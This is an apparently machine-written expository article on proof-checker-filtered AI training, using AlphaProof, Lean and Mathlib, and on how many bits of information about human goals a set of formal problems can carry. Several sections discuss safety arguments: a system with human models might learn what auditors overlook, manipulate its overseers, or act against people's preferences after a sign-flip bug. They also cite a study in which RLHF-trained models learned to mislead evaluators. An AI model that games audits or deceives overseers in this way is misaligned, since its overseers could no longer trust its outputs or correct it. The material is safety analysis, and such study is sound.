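# What human-written problem statements and formal specifications convey about human goals when a proof checker filters AI training

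## Proof-checked training and what people still supply

Verifier-filtered training is a way of improving an AI system in which a computer program decides which of the system's attempts it learns from. In mathematics, the program is usually part of a proof assistant, which is software for writing statements and proofs in a formal language precise enough for mechanical checking. The method needs no human graders, but people still supply most of the questions. They choose which statements the system should try to prove, they or a translation program put those statements into the formal language, and they write the definitions the statements use. Each of these choices carries some information about the people who made it. That is relevant to the idea in AI safety that an advanced system might be safer if it knew little about people.

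### A theorem, its proof and the kernel

The main proof assistant here is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's official tutorial. A tiny Lean theorem, a shorter version of one that Lean's tutorial uses, looks like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the name and the formal statement: for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. Everything after it is the proof. Lean treats a proof as an object that one can build and take apart, so this proof is a small function. It takes evidence h for "p and q", extracts the two halves, and joins them in reverse order. If the author had kept the halves in their original order, Lean would have reported an error.

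The kernel is the component that accepts or rejects the finished proof. *The Lean Language Reference*, the official manual, describes it as a minimal program that only checks proof terms, which are proofs with every step spelled out. Users seldom write long proof terms by hand. They type tactics, short commands that build the term for them. Tactics can be elaborate and full of bugs without doing harm, because the kernel checks the terms they produce. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide for programmers who want to write their own checker, calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion. To believe a proof, one needs to trust only the small checker, not the search that found the proof. This makes proof assistants convenient for machine learning, because a neural network can arrive at a proof by any route without anyone having to trust the network.

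Acceptance by Lean's kernel guarantees less than newcomers tend to expect. According to Lean's manual, Lean can establish that a theorem has a valid proof, but not what the theorem means. The same limit applies to the manual's strictest procedure, which is for proofs from an untrusted party, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file containing the statements, with a placeholder for each proof, and the other party submits a file of proofs. A tool called comparator then confirms that the statements match exactly, including their underlying definitions, that each configured kernel accepts the proofs, and that the proofs use only permitted axioms. The manual notes that users must still take some things on trust, including that the challenge file contains no human error.

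*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives a toy example of how a correct proof can mislead someone who misreads a definition. Suppose a person writes a library that defines `IsPrime` to mean "prime, and greater than 3". Lean will correctly accept a proof that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6. A reader who assumes that `IsPrime` just means "prime" will wrongly conclude that this is also true of 2 and 3.

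Definitions therefore matter as much as statements, and most Lean users take their definitions from Mathlib, the shared library of formal definitions and proved theorems that the Lean community created in 2017. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang counts about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically. They come from 770 contributors, and 28 maintainers decide which contributions go in. Statements vary greatly in how much they depend on such a library. As Guu points out, Fermat's Last Theorem uses only positive integers, addition, equality and powers, and anyone can inspect its formal statement in a minute. Guu's own theorem, which identifies the symmetries of a certain algebraic structure with the Monster group, is about as short, but its symbols depend on two repositories too large to inspect quickly.

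### Learning from checked proofs

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A round of training with a proof assistant goes roughly as follows.

1. The developers hand the model a formal statement without a proof.
2. The model writes one or many attempts at a proof.
3. The kernel accepts or rejects each attempt.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the accepted ones become more likely.
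5. The model moves on to other statements, including harder ones that it failed before.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this way, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) described in detail in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes other systems trained similarly. The DeepSeek-Prover models combined synthetic formal problems, self-training on verified proofs and rewards from the proof assistant. Kimina-Prover's developers applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-72B, an existing language model.

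A general language model has read an enormous amount of human writing, and learned a good deal about people from it, before it sees its first formal problem. Verifier-filtered training removes human judgement only from the filter. Anything the model learns about people from the problems adds to what it already knew, so a system trained from scratch on formal problems would show much more clearly what the problems themselves convey.

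The usual alternative is human-filtered training, in which people's judgements decide what the model learns from. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method, explain its standard form. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score r, on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

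P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives answer A about a 73% chance. Only differences in score matter, since adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

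In one example from the survey, a rater compared two models' answers when asked to name South Africa's president. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source because officeholders change. The rater preferred the longer answer, perhaps for its accuracy, perhaps for its caution or full sentences. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices will learn some mixture of these preferences. The choice also reflects the rater's circumstances. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, acknowledges that those models took on the preferences of a particular group of paid labelers, shaped by instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote.

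A rater's approval expresses a preference, whereas the kernel's acceptance shows only that the proof fits the statement. Anyone who has the statement, the proof and the library can work out the kernel's result without knowing anything about people, so the result adds no information about people beyond what those three already contain. Predicting a rater's choice, by contrast, requires knowing something about raters. In verifier-filtered training the model writes the proofs itself, so new information about people can enter only through the statements and the library.

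Proof checking is among the strictest forms of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this method as replacing the learned reward model with a verification function, so that a model earns reward only for responses that pass the check. The check may be a rule that compares final answers, a set of unit tests for a program, or another AI model that judges whether two expressions are equivalent. In the last case, some human judgement can return to the filter through the judging model's training.

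### The case against human models

In February 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should put more effort into safety approaches that work without human models. By a human model they mean, broadly, anything in a system that represents human preferences or imitates human thinking, such as a network that predicts whether a person would approve of a described outcome. Most safety proposals of the time relied on one. The first reason Kumar and Garrabrant gave for avoiding them concerns audits.

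Their argument starts by distinguishing what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as whether they approve of a result or whether it looks good in the time available. A model of humans captures those procedures. Suppose engineers have built a very capable system and want it to design a city's mass transit. They run it on data from invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with metrics and supporting arguments. They have only human judgement to decide whether to trust the system with the real city, so their decision depends on how strongly "this looks good to us" indicates "this is good". If the system used only knowledge of transit, a design that looks good probably is good, because the process didn't select for appearance. If the system also used a model of what people approve, looking good was part of the target, and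 a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one.

In an invented example, half of all candidate designs are good, and auditors pass 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. If the system has learned what auditors overlook, so that they pass 60% of its bad designs, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, even though the auditors work exactly as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this loss using mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, so the audit is no longer independent. They compare it to a student who revises from past exam papers, whose marks become a less and less reliable measure of how well the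 student knows the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. If auditors reject a strange design and the engineers rework the system until the auditors are satisfied, that cycle also selects for designs that satisfy auditors. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than at every step of training.

People who train models on human ratings had already met a version of this problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used workers from one labelling company both to train its models and to compare them afterwards. It called this "perilous" because good results would show that the model had fitted the raters, but not whether the ratings captured what anyone cared about. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the problem more directly by comparing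 two kinds of reward on question-answering and programming tasks. Under an imperfect training reward, models learned to persuade evaluators even when they were wrong. When the reward was correctness itself, meaning the right answer or a program that passed all its unit tests, models became more accurate, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The rate at which people approved wrong work also rose much less than under the imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, evaluators often marked themselves unsure because nothing had trained the explanations to convince. These results are close to what the audit argument predicts, but they are evidence only about the filter. Both rewards were applied to language models that had already learned about people from text, so the experiment cannot show how a system without a model of humans would behave.

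The other main reason in *Thoughts on Human Models* is the risk from bugs. If a programming error reversed the sign of a powerful system's objective, a system meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would work against them, guided by a detailed account of what people want. Knowledge of human psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate its overseers. And if a system has an accurate record of human values and pursues them, outsiders could threaten those values to influence it. The worst outcomes in each case depend on information about people, so a system without it is less likely to reach them.

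Kumar and Garrabrant name theorem proving as an example of a well-specified task that is independent of humans. But under the heading "Implicit Human Models", they concede that even tasks that look independent contain a little information about the human motives behind them. A transit system is for people to use, so it is hard to specify one without describing people. Abstract puzzles also contain information about their designers, and more of it if the designers chose the puzzles to encode practical human problems. This creates a trade-off, because the questions most worth answering are likely to reveal the most about the people asking them. Later writers have disputed other parts of the argument. The essay does not estimate how much information about humans such tasks contain, though this could be measured.

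### Interests, taste and goals

Human purpose has at least three layers, and a list of formal problems might convey each to a different degree, so the phrase "information about people" is too broad to use for measurement.

Interests are the subjects people study. Hubert and colleagues note that the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. A learner given only Olympiad problems could identify these subjects by sorting the problems.

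Taste is people's sense of which results in a subject are worth stating. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but no journal would print it. An editor has to judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and Lean helps only with correctness. To learn taste from a collection of problems, a system would have to notice the countless true statements missing from it because nobody bothered to pose them.

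Formal statements about software show most plainly what people want to happen in the world. One use of Lean listed by its nonprofit developer, Lean FRO, is SampCert, a verified library for differential privacy that runs in an Amazon cloud service. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A formal statement that a program respects this limit records people's wish that strangers not be able to work out their private details.

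The goals are harder to see in pure mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving and revises his answer four times. He starts with solving as many open problems as possible, then adds that someone should verify the solutions, that mathematicians should be able to understand them, that the community should digest and accept them, and that they should enter the definitive theory of the field. He says only the first of these was ever an explicit goal. A list of formal problems reflects that first goal and a proof checker handles verification, but neither reflects the other three. Tao also warns that goals which used to advance together may stop doing so once AI systems intensively pursue one of them.

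The layers also matter differently to the safety argument. Learning that people enjoy number theory hardly helps a system fool a transit auditor. Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind systems that have worked out what people want or what they will approve. Their concession therefore leaves open how much the choice of questions, when a proof checker does all the grading, conveys about each of interests, taste and goals.

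## Where human choices enter one training run

Measuring what a set of questions conveys about people requires first knowing what else people put into the same system. AlphaProof is a good case because Hubert and colleagues published the amount of data at each stage, the reward, and the settings of the program that assigns problems.

AlphaProof is built around a neural network with 3 billion parameters. The network takes in a proof state, which is Lean's text display of the available facts and open goals at some point in a proof. It outputs several tactics to try next and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. A search program runs those tactics in Lean, passes the resulting states back to the network, and mostly explores the branches that look most promising. During proving, the network never receives a problem's source, author or original wording.

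### Human text and human proofs

The developers first trained the network to predict the next token (word fragment) and to restore missing passages. The training data was about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, which the network went through about 50 times. The developers excluded Lean code to keep out formal solutions to the test problems. However, Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the broad web corpus they drew on may have included ordinary-language discussions of old competition problems.

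This is by far AlphaProof's largest human input, and the one least confined to mathematics. People write code for practical purposes, and they often add comments explaining what a program is for. A corpus like this probably contains information about all three layers of human purpose, including goals, and the network trains on it before it is given any formal theorems. The published results do not establish how much of that information the network retains after a million further training steps.

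The developers next trained the network to imitate human proofs. They took about 300,000 pairs from the human-written proofs in Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic the human author used there. The tactics total about 5 million tokens, one sixty-thousandth of the earlier text. The network learned Lean's syntax and the habits of expert users. It also learned to predict the number of steps left in each human proof, so before AlphaProof had proved anything, it judged a goal's difficulty by the length of people's proofs of similar goals. This stage took little compute, about 10 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's own AI chip).

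### The statements and the library

At the next stage, the developers introduced the problems. They started with about 1 million in ordinary language, and a translation system built on Google's Gemini model turned these into about 80 million formal statements, roughly 80 per problem. Some problems call for an answer rather than a proof, such as "find all n". A Lean statement must make a definite claim, so the developers collected plausible answers and inserted them into the statements. They also removed source documents that closely resembled the test problems, so people chose some of what the collection left out as well as what it contained.

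The developers also added about 3,500 statements that people had formalized by hand, fewer than one in 20,000 of the total. These statements came from an existing set of competition exercises, the examples used to train the translation system, and past exams from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

Producing the training questions by translation took about 100,000 TPU-days over the whole project, more than the roughly 80,000 used for the main round of reinforcement learning.

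The statements rely on Mathlib's definitions, and AlphaProof's proofs can use its theorems. The developers added a few definitions, about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics, many of which Mathlib has since adopted. Mathlib also limited which problems they could state. At the time it lacked parts of plane geometry, such as incircles, so many Olympiad geometry problems were impractical to state. Google DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, for those. AlphaProof's problems included little Olympiad geometry because Mathlib's contributors had not yet written the definitions, so the shortage is not evidence that people find the subject uninteresting.

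### Learning from proofs and disproofs

In the main loop, a central program called the matchmaker picks a statement and assigns a worker program, with equal probability, either to prove it or to disprove it by proving its negation. The worker searches until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Lean checks the result, and the network then trains on the successful proofs and disproofs.

The translation system's mistakes can be useful because false statements can be disproved. Suppose a problem says that n² > n for every whole number n above 1, and the translation drops the words "above 1". The new statement fails at n = 1, but disproving it is still a sound exercise. For this reason, Hubert and colleagues say that every statement was worth attempting, whether or not it matched its source.

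The coin toss also means that the network never has to infer whether the person who wrote a problem thought the statement was true. A student who reads "prove that" can assume that the examiner believes the statement and skip looking for a counterexample, but AlphaProof assigns its workers at random to prove or disprove a statement.

The network does not train on failed attempts, although they do change the matchmaker's records. If AlphaProof never proves or disproves a statement, the network learns nothing from it, however much people care about it, even if it is a famous open problem.

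Training also continues to use human proofs after the imitation stage. In the settings Hubert and colleagues list, each training step uses a batch of 4,096 pairs of proof state and tactic. AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs supply 90% of the batch, and the same 300,000 Mathlib pairs supply the other 10%. Over a million steps, this comes to about 410 million draws from the human set, or roughly 1,400 per pair on average, compared with about seven in the imitation stage.

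Seeing the same pairs again teaches the network nothing new about people, but it keeps pulling the network towards human ways of proving things while the other 90% of the batch may pull it elsewhere. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe an open prover modelled on AlphaProof that also keeps 10% human data, which they say is meant to make training more stable.

### What counts as a good proof

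Many different proofs of a statement can be correct, and the reward expresses which of them the developers preferred. Each tactic costs one point. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the longest branch determines the total:

G(s) = −1 + min G(sᵢ),

where s is the current state, the sᵢ are the states that the tactic leaves, and a finished goal scores 0. Suppose the opening tactic leaves two parts, which need three and five more steps. The score is −1 − 5 = −6, although the whole proof contains nine tactics. A different opening that left two parts of four steps each would score −5. The rule therefore favours short proofs and even splits.

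The search program uses the same idea to compare possible moves. If a move leaves an estimated T steps to go, its value is 0.99^(T−1), which is 1 when one step remains and about 0.61 when 50 remain. The program adds an exploration bonus to this value for moves it has seldom tried.

Mathematicians like short proofs too, so the reward partly reflects human taste. But it counts only tactics, and gives no credit for clarity or for an idea that might be useful elsewhere. In one proof that Hubert and colleagues publish, of a 1996 Putnam problem about two circles, AlphaProof packed long chains of reasoning into single commands and named a variable "and". Few human authors would write that way. The network did so even though it had trained on Mathlib throughout.

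People also set the rules for accepting a proof. Lean's ordinary checker rechecks every finished proof, which may use only the three axioms built into Lean. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The axiom of choice lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection without a rule for picking it. Quotient soundness lets a proof treat related objects as one object, just as 1:00 and 13:00 are the same time on a twelve-hour clock. Some mathematicians reject choice, so allowing it is a human decision, but the decision is so conventional that it reveals little about the people who made it.

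How strictly the developers enforce these rules affects what a prover can learn. Kripner and Straka first used a Lean interface in which the kernel did not check every step, and their prover found 12 false proofs that the interface accepted.

Finally, the developers limited how much computation each attempt could use. A worker starts with 250 simulations, each of which extends the search by one path. Each recent failure on the same statement multiplies that number by 1.17, up to 16,000, so eight failures raise it to about 880. The developers also limited the time for each tactic and the size of numbers. These limits help determine which provable statements AlphaProof proves, and therefore which ones it learns from.

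### How the matchmaker ranks statements

A question distribution consists of the statements a system trains on and how often it attempts each one. People and the translation system supplied AlphaProof's statements, but the matchmaker set the frequencies. Hubert and colleagues give the matchmaker's rules and weights as follows.

| Class | Record of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | Untried, tried fewer than 8 times, or solved in some recent attempts but not all | 1.0 |
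| Undecided | Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | Disproved once | 0.0 |

Suppose that, late in training, 50 million statements are fully proved, 24 million disproved, 5 million undecided and 1 million interesting. If the weights act as relative odds, the interesting statements, which are one eightieth of the collection, receive about 65% of all attempts, the undecided ones 32% and the fully proved ones 3%.

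The word "interesting" is misleading here, because in the matchmaker it means that a statement is about as hard as the prover can currently manage. The matchmaker's only evidence is the record of past attempts, so a celebrated theorem and a pointless identity with the same record get the same weight. Once AlphaProof can reliably prove that there are infinitely many primes, that statement's weight drops from 1.0 to 0.001, although mathematicians did not lose interest in the theorem when Euclid proved it. A conjecture that people have cared about for centuries would fall to 0.1 after eight failures.

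Difficulty is somewhat related to human interest. People who set competitions avoid problems that are trivial or hopeless, and teachers choose exercises similarly. But any such overlap with human interest comes from difficulty alone. Hubert and colleagues also use "interestingness" in its ordinary sense, listing it with mathematical taste and beauty as things that AI might be given an understanding of, and they call how to do this an open research question.

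The matchmaker therefore obscures one clue to what people like, which is how many versions of an exercise they write. People may write thousands of versions of a favourite exercise, but AlphaProof soon masters the easy ones and almost stops attempting them, so the amount of practice no longer reflects the exercise's popularity. The network can still learn from which statements it receives, but how often it receives them depends mostly on its own abilities.

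### Human inputs in newer open provers

NanoProof follows AlphaProof's design on a much smaller scale. Goedel-Prover-V2 (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from an existing language model and writes whole proofs.

| | AlphaProof | NanoProof | Goedel-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New network, 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | New network, 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code | Qwen3, a general language model |
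| Proofs to imitate at first | 300,000 steps from Mathlib | 258,000 steps from Mathlib | Proofs by another AI prover |
| Material for reinforcement learning | About 80 million statements | 96,967 statements | About 46,000 or 67,000 inputs, depending on model size |
| Statements it favours | New ones and those with a mixed record | The same, but fewer with one-tactic proofs | Only those it solves in up to 75% of attempts, but not in none |

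NanoProof solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a set of school competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version of the set, using two TPU-minutes per problem. The gap doesn't measure how much the extra human text helped, because NanoProof also used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

Human choices also shaped the earlier models behind Goedel-Prover-V2. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes developers fitting a reward model to human preference data, and people checking answers to questions that another model kept getting wrong. Goedel-Prover-V2's first examples came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had learned reasoning patterns from the general model DeepSeek-V3, according to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025). Human-filtered training can thus shape a prover even when Lean checks every proof it learns from.

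Lin and colleagues also used some human judgement in choosing statements. They had a language model write easier and harder variants of existing problems, then asked a model to discard those that were too simple. They instructed it to treat simple calculations and one-step linear equations as too simple, and to keep problems about whole numbers, matrices and functional equations, partly because these might shed light on other hard problems. Unlike AlphaProof's matchmaker, this filter is based on an opinion about which kinds of mathematics are worth practising.

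In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) mixed conversation, general knowledge and safety examples into the training of a 560-billion-parameter prover so that it would keep its general knowledge and still work as an ordinary assistant.

### Are the questions the remaining human input?

The kernel graded AlphaProof's proofs, but humans supplied more than the questions. The network trained on human text before it saw the questions, and every batch afterwards included human proofs. The questions may add little to what the network learns about human interests from these sources, because it has already read people discussing similar Olympiad problems on the web. This is even more true of provers built on general language models.

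The word "remaining" would suit a prover that started with random weights and learned only from formal statements and whether the kernel accepted its proofs. Its developers would still choose the axioms, the reward and the limits, but those choices could be described in a page or two.

Kripner and Straka describe NanoProof as trained from scratch, meaning that they did not start from anyone else's model. Its training still begins with supervised stages, which they consider necessary because producing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. Lean would reject almost everything an untrained network wrote, so a system that learns only from successes would have almost nothing to learn from.

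## How many bits a choice of questions can carry

Information theory limits how much a prover can learn about people if it is trained from scratch on only formal statements and its own checked proofs. Let G be the purposes of the people who posed the problems, which can mean their interests, taste or goals, depending on what one wants to measure. Let S be the formal statements, including the library definitions they use, and let W be the network's weights after training.

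### A ceiling on what the weights can hold

The mutual information between G and S is

I(G;S) = Σ p(g,s) log₂ [ p(g,s) / (p(g) p(s)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of a purpose g and a collection of statements s. Each fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if purposes had no bearing on statements. If they have none, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. The total also can't exceed the uncertainty about G at the outset. Someone wondering which of two equally likely sponsors posed a set of problems has one bit to learn, however many problems there are.

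The data processing inequality is the rule that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A photocopy of a letter can't reveal more about the writer than the letter does. Here the processing is training, which turns S into W with the help of other ingredients, such as the random starting weights and the random choices made during search. Suppose that these ingredients tell someone who already has the statements nothing more about G. Then the weights tell that person nothing more either, so I(G;W|S) = 0, where the bar means "given". The information that S and W together hold about G can be split in two ways:

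I(G;S) + I(G;W|S) = I(G;W) + I(G;S|W).

The second term is zero and the last cannot be negative, so

I(G;W) ≤ I(G;S).

Suppose the posers have one of 1,024 equally likely goals, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and the problem statements carry 1 bit of information about which one. Fano's inequality, a standard result linking uncertainty to error rates, then implies that no method of examining the weights can identify the goal more than about 16% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess.

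Neither the kernel nor AlphaProof's matchmaker loosens the bound, because neither has any other source of information about people.

The condition on the other ingredients is stricter than it looks. It is not enough that they reveal nothing about G on their own. A message scrambled with a random key is meaningless, and so is the key, but together they give everything away. Text that a model has read can work like a key. To a prover trained from scratch, a statement about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points) shows only that somebody studies lattices. A language model that has read about cryptography also knows that some encryption schemes are secure only if such vectors are hard to find, so the same statement hints at a wish for secrecy. If R is the human text and human proofs used in training, the bound becomes

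I(G;W) ≤ I(G;R) + I(G;S|R).

The last term is the information the questions add. It can be larger than I(G;S), as in the lattice example, or smaller, if the model has already trained on the same people's discussions of the same problems. For AlphaProof, the term for human text is probably much larger than the term for the questions.

### Eighty translations of one problem

AlphaProof's developers turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, but the number of problems is the one to use when measuring information about G. The poser's purpose shapes the original wording, and the translator works from that wording. If the translator has no other source of information about G, the data processing inequality applies again, and the roughly 80 translations of a problem together carry at most as much information about G as its original wording. Together they may carry more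 than any single translation, because one may keep a condition that another dropped. Once they capture everything the original wording conveys about G, further translations add no information about it.

The assumption fails in this case because the translator was built on Gemini, which learned from human text. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every number has a prime factor. The formal version has to specify which numbers, and a translator trained on a lot of mathematics will write "every whole number above 1", because it has learned that this is what people mean.

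How much this matters depends on whose purposes G describes. A translator's training text probably includes nothing about what one particular sponsor privately wants, so the argument roughly holds for that G. But the text includes a great deal about what mathematicians in general care about, so the argument is weaker when G describes their purposes.

Mutual information also assumes a reader with unlimited time and computing power, which no network has. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning with a verifier, refers to a measure called V-information, which allows that a learner may receive information it cannot use. Eighty phrasings of a problem might help a network of limited size extract information it would have missed in a single phrasing, even though the number of bits available would be the same.

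### Telling two sponsors apart

In an invented example, sponsor A draws 50% of its problems from number theory and sponsor B draws 40%. An observer who knows both habits receives a stream of problems from one of them and starts out thinking A and B equally likely. Each number theory problem multiplies the odds on A by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which is 0.32 bits in A's favour. Each problem from another subject multiplies them by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which is 0.26 bits against. If A is the true sponsor, both kinds are equally common, so the average gain per statement is

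0.5 × 0.32 − 0.5 × 0.26 ≈ 0.029 bits

If B is the true sponsor, the average gain in B's favour, calculated from the unrounded figures, is also about 0.029 bits. About 340 statements therefore give 10 bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so the observer ends up with odds near 1,000 to 1.

That is an average. The standard deviation after 340 statements is about 5.4 bits, so a typical run ends with odds between 25 to 1 and 43,000 to 1, and roughly 3% of runs favour the wrong sponsor. The number of statements needed rises steeply as the sponsors become more alike. Reaching 10 bits would take about 1,400 statements if B's share were 45%, and about 35,000 if it were 49%.

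These are bits of evidence, which can accumulate without limit, but the mutual information between the statements and the sponsor's identity can't exceed 1 bit, because the identity contains only 1 bit. One statement provides about 0.007 bits of mutual information, and the total approaches 1 bit as the observer becomes certain who the sponsor is.

Evidence adds up this way only if the problems are drawn independently. An observer who mistook 80 translations of each problem for 80 separate problems would reach odds of 1,000 to 1 after about four problems, when those four really supplied about an eighth of a bit of evidence in total. But a million independent problems could, in principle, distinguish two sponsors whose shares of number theory differed by a fifth of a percentage point.

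Privacy researchers have studied whether trained weights keep this kind of information, a problem they call "property inference". In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on conversations between patients and doctors, then tried to recover facts about the whole collection, such as the share of patients who were female. One method was to prompt the model with a line like "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", sample many continuations and count how many showed the property. For the other, they trained a series of models on data with known shares and fitted a predictor of the share from how often certain words appeared in each model's output.

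Some of their models learned only to produce the doctor's answer when given the patient's message, much as a prover learns to write proofs for given statements. The word-count method worked particularly well on these models when the property showed up mainly in the patients' messages, so a model trained only to produce answers can still store information about the questions in its weights. Unlike the doctors' answers, which humans wrote, a prover's proofs are its own. A sponsor's fondness for number theory would probably still leave a trace in those proofs, since they would use theorems from that field.

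Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, measure such leaks by how many training samples an attacker would have to see directly to learn as much as the model reveals. If someone could examine a prover's weights and name the right sponsor 97% of the time, the weights would reveal as much as about 340 statements in the example above. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) found that leakage varied widely between datasets, from very little for most tests on Texas hospital records to exceptionally high for a graph of research papers. A collection's mutual information with its posers is therefore a poor guide to how much any particular network retains.

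The size of the update sets a separate limit. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which then reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The 13 numbers took up 26 bytes, so the update could hold at most 208 bits of information, whether about the problems or the people who wrote them. Supervised training, which imitates worked answers, did poorly with updates that small. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve an already capable model while adding very little information to it. But 208 bits is more than enough to record which of two sponsors posed the problems, and training all of a prover's billions of parameters imposes no comparably low limit.

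### Opposite goals, identical problems

People with different goals can pose the same problems. Suppose a security team wants to know whether a cipher can be broken so that it can stop using the cipher if so, and a criminal wants to know so that he can read other people's messages. Both pose the statement that some algorithm recovers the key within a certain number of steps, and they make the same choice on every related problem. They are then equally likely to pose each statement, so even a million statements leave the odds between them unchanged. Someone could tell them apart by finding out who they are or watching what they do with the proofs, but a prover given only the statements has neither kind of evidence.

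If the team posed the statement and the criminal posed its negation, their two collections would differ. AlphaProof would still face nearly the same pair of tasks, because a coin toss decides whether it tries to prove or disprove each statement.

Researchers who try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour face a more general form of this limit. They have to work out both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. Someone who wants to win at chess and plays well makes the same moves as someone who wants to lose and is perfectly bad at losing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule out the second explanation, because reversing both the goal and the method takes hardly any extra description.

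*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* uses the example of a person bidding for chocolate. An attractive description raises the bid, perhaps because the wording biases the person, or perhaps because they enjoy the chocolate more when it comes with that description. With a second possible bias added, six combinations of preference and bias produce the same bids. If all six are equally likely, choosing between them takes about 2.6 bits of information, which further bids cannot provide. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the general point that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does. The missing information has to come from what the essay calls normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which parts of behaviour express what a person wants.

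### What a learner must assume about the person choosing

Several methods make such assumptions explicit, and the most general comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat any human action as a choice c from a set of options C, made by someone who is more likely to choose options that lead to better results:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

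where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The reward r measures how much the person values an outcome. The grounding function ψ specifies what outcome each option leads to, and β is how reliably the person picks the best one. A learner works backwards with Bayes' rule from the choice to the reward.

Suppose an engineer has time to pose only one statement about a hospital's drug pump, either that it never exceeds the maximum dose or that its log never loses an entry. If she cares about patients, the dose statement is worth 2 to her and the log statement 0. If she cares about record-keeping, the values are reversed. With β = 1, she chooses the dose statement with probability 88% in the first case and 12% in the second, so choosing it gives 2.9 bits of evidence that she cares about patients rather than record-keeping. If β is 0.1, she chooses almost at random, and the same choice gives only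 0.29 bits.

Only the product of β and r affects the probabilities, so changing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. A person who tends to choose what serves their goal therefore looks the same as a person with the opposite goal who tends to choose what defeats it. Learners avoid this problem by assuming that β is positive, which is a normative assumption of the kind described above.

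The set of options matters as much as β. If the library had no way to describe the pump's log, the engineer would have posed the dose statement whatever she cared about, and her choice would carry no information. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may guess an unstated set of options wrongly and so draw worse conclusions. For mathematical problems, the set is almost always unstated. It consists of everything the poser could have thought of and expressed, and it depends on their education and the library as well as on what they wanted.

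It is also hard to say what outcome a mathematical problem leads to. For the drug pump, the natural answer is a pump that behaves as described. But the author of an Olympiad problem wanted to find out which contestants could solve it, and nothing else depended on the theorem. A developer who later gives the problem to a prover wants a better prover and may not care about the theorem. A learner that treats the problem statement as a description of a desired outcome therefore misreads both the author and the developer.

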